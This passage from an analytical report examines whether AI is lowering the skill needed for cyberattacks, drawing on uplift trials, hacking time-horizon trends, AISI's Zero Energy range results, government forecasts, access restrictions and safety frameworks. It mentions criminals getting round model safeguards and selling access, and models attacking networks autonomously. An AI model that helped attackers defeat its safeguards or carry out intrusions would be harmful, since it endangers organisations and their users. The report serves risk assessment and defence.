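That evidence is weak even for the world without AI. Murray and colleagues assume that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, and that 80 of those gangs attack companies of the right size. From survey figures, they estimate that 32 of the 80 both steal and lock data, and that about ten of the 32 get in through software weaknesses. They give a plausible range of 1 to 40 for that final number.

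The figures with AI come from the simulated experts, but this is the only example that human experts estimated too. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of those from the nine human experts on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected total losses to increase far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

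In this example, the simulated experts' estimates of total yearly losses with the AI of 2025 range from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. A six-point improvement in one step is tiny compared with that uncertainty. The models are more useful for identifying which missing fact would change the answer most. Here, that seems to be how many more people would attack, which a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle.

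The method also works poorly for people who are new to a type of crime. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. Presumably none do so today, so the starting number is zero, and multiplying it can't produce a realistic forecast. Ratios fail for the same reason in trials where results are close to zero. The problem is most serious for attacks that AI might make possible for novices for the first time.

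### Old models, volunteers and missing failures

Human trials are often out of date by the time they are published. RAND's human trial ended in January 2026, and by April an agent could solve every challenge in it. A slow trial can still describe the models it used accurately, but readers may assume its results apply to the latest ones. Automated tests are quicker and easier to repeat, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that they are poor at imitating the back-and-forth of real misuse. Tests of a model working alone, including those used to measure its time horizon, leave out the operator.

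Compared with volunteers, criminals may be not only differently motivated but also less worried about breaking rules and more experienced at getting round refusals. *Measuring skill-based uplift* states that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible to recruit. Researchers can at least record each participant's background and experience with AI, which would help readers judge how far a result applies to other people.

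The control group can also cheat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people assigned to work without AI may use it at home, especially if they can earn a bonus for doing well. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI and 50% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the group's success rate rises to 35%, and the measured gain from AI shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15.

Comparing people with their own earlier work removes some of the noise, but the later work may also be better because people had more time. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without AI and revise it with AI on a second day. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day.

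Most practice targets have no defenders, and the risk models also do little to account for how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks.

Incident reports involve real criminals and real defenders, but they mostly cover the criminals investigators catch. Suppose half of all criminals are skilled, and investigators catch 5% of the skilled ones and 20% of the others. Then 80% of the people they catch will be unskilled. If they later catch 10% of the skilled criminals and still 20% of the others, that share falls to 67%, and criminals will seem to have become more skilled even though only detection has changed.

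Failures are even harder to count. Murray and colleagues note that attackers usually talk only about their successes, and that victims can report only the attacks they notice. Without a count of failures, we can't calculate a success rate or the time spent per success. Developers can see some failed attempts in their own records, but the risk score used by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic doesn't measure how much skill a user needed.

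### The same test for every generation of models

The most useful design would be a trial that researchers repeat with each generation of models, using the same tasks but new novices. Today's trials differ in their tasks, participants and time limits as well as in their models, so we can't tell how much of the difference between two results is due to AI. The novices have to be new because people learn from doing the tasks.

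Each round would need at least three randomly assigned groups: one with only the internet, one with the newest AI, and one with a model from an earlier round. The difference between the two AI groups' results would show how much the AI had improved. If people did better with the older model than people had in the previous round, it would probably be because users had become better at working with AI. An open-weight model would be the safest choice for the older model, because researchers could keep using it after its developer retired it.

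The internet-only group also has to be new each time, because everyday tools keep gaining AI features. For hacking, a fourth group could use ready-made scripts without AI.

The tasks would have to range from easy to very hard, so that the trial could still measure improvement after the first round or two. Researchers would also have to keep some of them secret, because a later model might otherwise have seen the solutions during training. Some targets should have defenders who respond in the same way in every round. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 16 people who work on such trials, lists standardised task libraries and versioned testing systems among the emerging solutions. Both would make the trial easier to repeat.

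The main objection is cost. With 120 people in each of three groups, one round would need 360 people to test one skill level and 1,080 to test three. *Measuring skill-based uplift* argues that such work is too expensive and slow to play more than a very limited role in ongoing assessments of AI risk.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people, though. If AI raised novices' success from 25% to 75%, a trial would need fewer than 20 people per group. Agents may already have effects of that size on standard hacking challenges. A small trial in which real novices install and run an agent would therefore be a cheap first step, and it would fill the main gap in RAND's re-run, where researchers gave the instructions. Automated tests could then show when a new model had improved enough to justify another trial.

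Each round should report the success rate at every skill level, the time and money spent per success, and the help people had to give the agent. The results could replace some of the expert guesses in the risk models, beginning with the chance of success at each step. The models would still need guesses about how many people would attack, because a volunteer's success on a practice network doesn't show whether they would commit a real crime.

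## How fast is the requirement falling, and can it be forecast?

Nobody has repeated the same trial of novices with each new generation of models, so there is no direct record of how fast the skill requirement is falling. Researchers have tracked how difficult a hacking task models can complete by themselves. By that measure, AI's ability has doubled every few months, and in 2026 it rose faster than they expected. A forecast of the skill requirement also has to account for the work these tests leave out and the delay before low-skilled operators can use the best models.

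### Measuring ability in hours

The usual measure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation group METR developed the method for software engineering. Researchers find out how long human experts take over a set of tasks, then have a model attempt all of them. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take experts longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results. A common form is

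*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose *h* is three hours and *k* is 1. The model completes four fifths of the tasks that take an expert 45 minutes, half of those that take three hours, and a fifth of those that take 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is 45 minutes and its 50% horizon is three hours, so horizons from two studies are comparable only if both use the same success rate.

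The hours describe how hard a task is for a person. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, they don't measure how long an agent can work unattended. An agent might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person three hours.

Researchers find the trend by plotting the best models' horizons against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. If the horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*).

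### Two estimates of the trend

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, applied METR's method to offensive hacking in a study with ten professional security experts. The method estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks the model completes half the time. The study found that this horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of roughly three hours.

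That three-hour figure depends on how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each model could use. The limit was two million. When Lyptus re-ran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a limit of ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress. Re-running only the failures can only raise a score, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. But an attacker can also try again, and can pay for more tokens if the target is valuable enough.

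The study grew out of an earlier one that shows how much the method matters. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of about five months, close to the later figure, but a horizon of only six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Taken literally, the difference between that horizon and the one for Opus 4.6, which was in use by April 2026, would mean that ability had doubled about every two months. The studies more likely measured different things. Peters gave each model a single attempt and listed this as a limitation.

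In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months, using an 80% success rate and its own self-contained hacking tasks. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

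The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks. The horizons themselves are less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours.

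By spring 2026 those six tasks were too easy to produce useful horizon estimates for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the best models fail so rarely that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes.

### How much the doubling time matters

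A difference of even a few months in the doubling time compounds, so forecasts move further apart over time. The table starts from an illustrative horizon of three hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8.5 hours | 24 hours | 30 months |
| 5.7 months | 13 hours | 56 hours | 21 months |
| 4.7 months | 18 hours | 103 hours | 18 months |

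After one year, the fastest estimate gives about twice the horizon of the slowest, and after two years more than four times. AISI's estimate moved from the top row to the bottom row within three months. Under its November estimate, a model that can complete hacking tasks that take an expert a full working week would arrive a year later than under its February estimate.

### The hardest test so far

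No comparable time horizon seems to exist for the models of autumn 2026. The best recent evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. In each of the earlier ranges, the institute planted a weak route for models to find. The newest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

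| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Even that is far above GPT-5.5's best reported result on an easier range in the spring, which was three successes in ten attempts.

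OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July, so models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a few months. This may exaggerate how suddenly they improved, because a model that completes nine tenths of a range counts as a failure, just like one that never starts. AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The range had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders. The result strongly suggests that a model can find its own way through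 a fairly secure network, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could do so unnoticed.

### What a longer horizon leaves to the operator

A time horizon measures a model's ability rather than the skill its user needs. In these tests, the researchers install the software, choose a target that can be beaten, state the goal and check whether the model reached it. A model could have a horizon of 100 hours and still be of little use to someone who can't do those things or has no way to sell what the model steals. The Korean bank attacker's agent got into the banks, but the attacker apparently had to ask Claude where to sell the data.

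Supervising an agent takes some skill too. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people who move from hacking to supervising need to understand what the AI can and can't do, and recognise when to step in. This fits the university contest, where someone with reverse-engineering experience rescued a stuck agent. But the newest model never needed rescuing on Zero Energy.

The skill requirement probably doesn't fall smoothly as the horizon grows. When an attack is longer than the model can handle, someone needs the expertise to divide it into parts, check each result and repair what went wrong. Once the model can complete the whole attack, most of that work disappears at once. RAND's re-test with an agent may be an example of such a drop. For a given attack, a steady doubling of the horizon could make almost no difference to novices for years, then a very large one within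 a few months. This makes the date of the change hard to predict even if the trend holds.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts specific enough to check. In January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker over the next two years. It used a four-level scale: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

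| Step | Highly capable states | Other states and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

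The ratings for novices have proved fairly accurate. AI was soon writing personalised phishing emails for a few cents each, and by August 2025 it had supplied a ransomware seller with code that the seller apparently couldn't have written. Few of the users Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used AI to help them move through a network, and there is no evidence that those who did were novices.

The ratings for skilled attackers were too low. By November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do most of the work of an espionage campaign. VoidLink became public in January 2026, just as the forecast period ended, and showed that a capable developer could get far more than minimal help with malware.

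The NCSC expected advanced uses to require specialist AI expertise and good training data, such as a large set of existing malware, which would favour rich states. The attackers instead used general-purpose models that anyone could pay for. In its assessment, the NCSC did allow a "realistic possibility" that these advantages would matter less as better models spread, and it assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

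NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* made the second, bolder forecast in May 2025. It said that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Zero Energy proved this wrong before the end of 2026, if a practice network counts. The forecast is still open for attacks on real, defended organisations, since people chose the targets and made the important decisions in the best-documented campaigns.

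Even a clear miss would count only moderately against the NCSC. On the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 30% should happen about 30% of the time, so a single forecast can't settle whether the NCSC's methods are sound.

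The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 stated that AI could not reliably carry out a long attack without people. That should have been safer than a forecast, because it described the present. About two months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack, though not consistently. By autumn the statement no longer held, even with the qualifier "reliably", at least on practice networks. The models that solved Zero Energy formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools.

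AISI's staff were surprised too. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC warned on the same day that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and this presumably applies to the NCSC's own analyses from that period.

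These mistaken forecasts all underestimated what AI can do without a person, but forecasts of what people would do with AI have sometimes overestimated it. Forecasters expected AI to help novices more in the 2025 biology trial than it did. In its first assessment, the NCSC also expected novices to break into more accounts and devices, but two years later researchers reading criminal forums had still not found beginners who had succeeded at hacking with AI. So far, extrapolating models' test scores has predicted the abilities of later models better than it has predicted what criminals will do with them.

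In its newest forecasts, which run to 2028, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that states including China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It also thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology on a large scale (RUSI, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*). None of these forecasts specifies how skilled the attackers will be. A professional ransomware gang could fulfil the first one even if AI had not changed who is able to attack.

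### When do low-skilled operators get the best models?

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, whereas the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra refuses or limits some help with hacking. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, through its Daybreak programme. Thesis9 reports that these users go through extra vetting and that OpenAI still monitors what they do. OpenAI had earlier limited GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Anthropic went further in April 2026, releasing Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

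If an agent can hack by itself, access to the agent matters more than hacking skill. An operator who once needed years of training might now need a convincing identity, an employer that the developer trusts, and a reason for asking. Novices are badly placed to get round such checks. In the university contest, nearly all the errors that safeguards caused happened to inexperienced users, and forum members complained that new ways of defeating safeguards stopped working within a week. Access, unlike a learned skill, can also be taken away, because the developer can close the account.

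However, skilled people can get past the checks and sell the result. In May 2025 the NCSC expected criminals to concentrate on getting round safeguards and to offer AI tools as a service. Criminals already trade stolen accounts and access keys. Customers of such a service face two barriers, the price and the risk of being cheated, as in the rest of the cybercrime trade.

One company's restrictions also stop working when another company's model catches up. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 could complete the simulated attack that only Mythos Preview had completed in April. Open-weight models are harder to restrict because their developers can't monitor users or close accounts. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

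If horizons double every 4.7 months and open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, the best open-weight model has a horizon roughly half to a third as long as the best closed one. The lag also indicates roughly when restrictions on a particular model will stop mattering. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could appear earlier or later than that, and a delay is more likely if open-weight developers lack chips or keep their strongest models private.

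Before people can use a downloadable model, someone has to run it on expensive hardware or sell access to it, and someone has to build an agent around it. The agent's builder can be a stranger who means no harm, as with ARTEX, the free tool that the Korean bank attacker used. Criminals' habits may take longer to change. Criminals on the forums began using Claude for coding on a large scale only in January 2026, months after the tools became widely available.

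### Can developers leave the knowledge out?

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on monitoring, but they can try to keep a model from learning how to attack. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model still scored well above the previous version, which got 33%.

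The filtered model failed 19% of the problems instead of 9.5%. But it kept about five sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, so an operator switching from the older model would still have gained a great deal. Much of hacking is reading code, understanding how systems work and testing ideas, and a developer can't remove all of those abilities without ruining the model for ordinary programming.

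Filtering training data has an advantage over refusals, because a user can't prompt a model to reveal something it never learned. A person would have to retrain the model on the missing material, which takes expertise and computing power. But only one person has to do this and share the result, so filtering probably delays novices more than it stops them.

The value of a few months' delay depends on what defenders do with it. AISI describes the present as a critical window for building resilience and expects access to today's restricted capabilities to spread. Restricted access lets security teams find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have the same tools. The NCSC wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Well-run companies may manage that. A small firm with an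 old server and no security staff could be just as exposed when the delay ends, and a novice with an agent would be willing to attack it. In 2025 the NCSC predicted a similar divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that don't.

Access limits can therefore replace skill as a barrier only while every developer with a sufficiently capable model applies them. Developers have all done so for months at a time, but the record of open-weight models gives no reason to expect this to last for years.

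### Whose ability do safety frameworks measure?

AI developers publish frameworks that tie stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, and some of these thresholds mention the operator's skill. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year made a similar distinction between people with basic technical backgrounds and state weapons programmes.

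For hacking, OpenAI's framework rates a model by the work it can do. A model can reach "High" by removing the bottlenecks, mainly labour, that stop cyber operations from growing. One criterion for "Critical" is that the model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold, and AISI's results support that rating, according to Thesis9.

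Google DeepMind has used both approaches. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks. The February 2025 version replaced this with a threshold for AI that could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. A model can cross one threshold without crossing the other. An AI that cut the cost of an expert team's attacks to a tenth would cross the 2025 threshold even if no amateur could use it, while one that let amateurs do what experts already do cheaply would cross the 2024 threshold but might not cross the 2025 one.

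OpenAI's Critical criterion comes closest to describing an attack with no skill requirement, because the operator supplies only a goal. But a company can test for it without recruiting any novices, as AISI did. To learn who could misuse a model, the developer also has to test people using it with the safeguards that the public version will have.

### Signs of a further fall

Several developments would show that the skill requirement was still falling, and most of them would be visible to outsiders.

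| Sign | Where things stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Novices who install and direct an agent themselves succeed about as often as professionals | RAND's researchers, not novices, gave its agent the instructions |
| An agent completes a cyber range while a security team tries to stop it | Zero Energy had automated defences but no active team |
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | AISI had published results only for OpenAI's models |
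| Police identify an untrained person who broke into several well-defended organisations | The Korean attacker's background was still in dispute |
| Beginners on criminal forums report successes and write guides | Up to July 2026 they mostly complained that the tools didn't help |
| More low-skilled users get AI's help to move through victims' networks | 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used AI for this, at any skill level |
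| Criminals pay less for human hackers while attacks become more common | Penetration testers were earning about $4,000 a month in the latest job data, from mid-2025 |

The first sign would be the most direct evidence and probably the easiest to look for. The third would be an early warning that the strongest capability now limited to vetted users was about to become available to anyone. Arrests and job advertisements would come later but would show how criminals had actually used that capability.

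We will probably learn much less from how intruders get in. Constantin reports that 88% of the incidents the NCSC recorded at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or a weakness in a system open to the internet. An AI agent working for a novice would use the same four, so the figure could stay at 88% even if the people behind the attacks changed completely.
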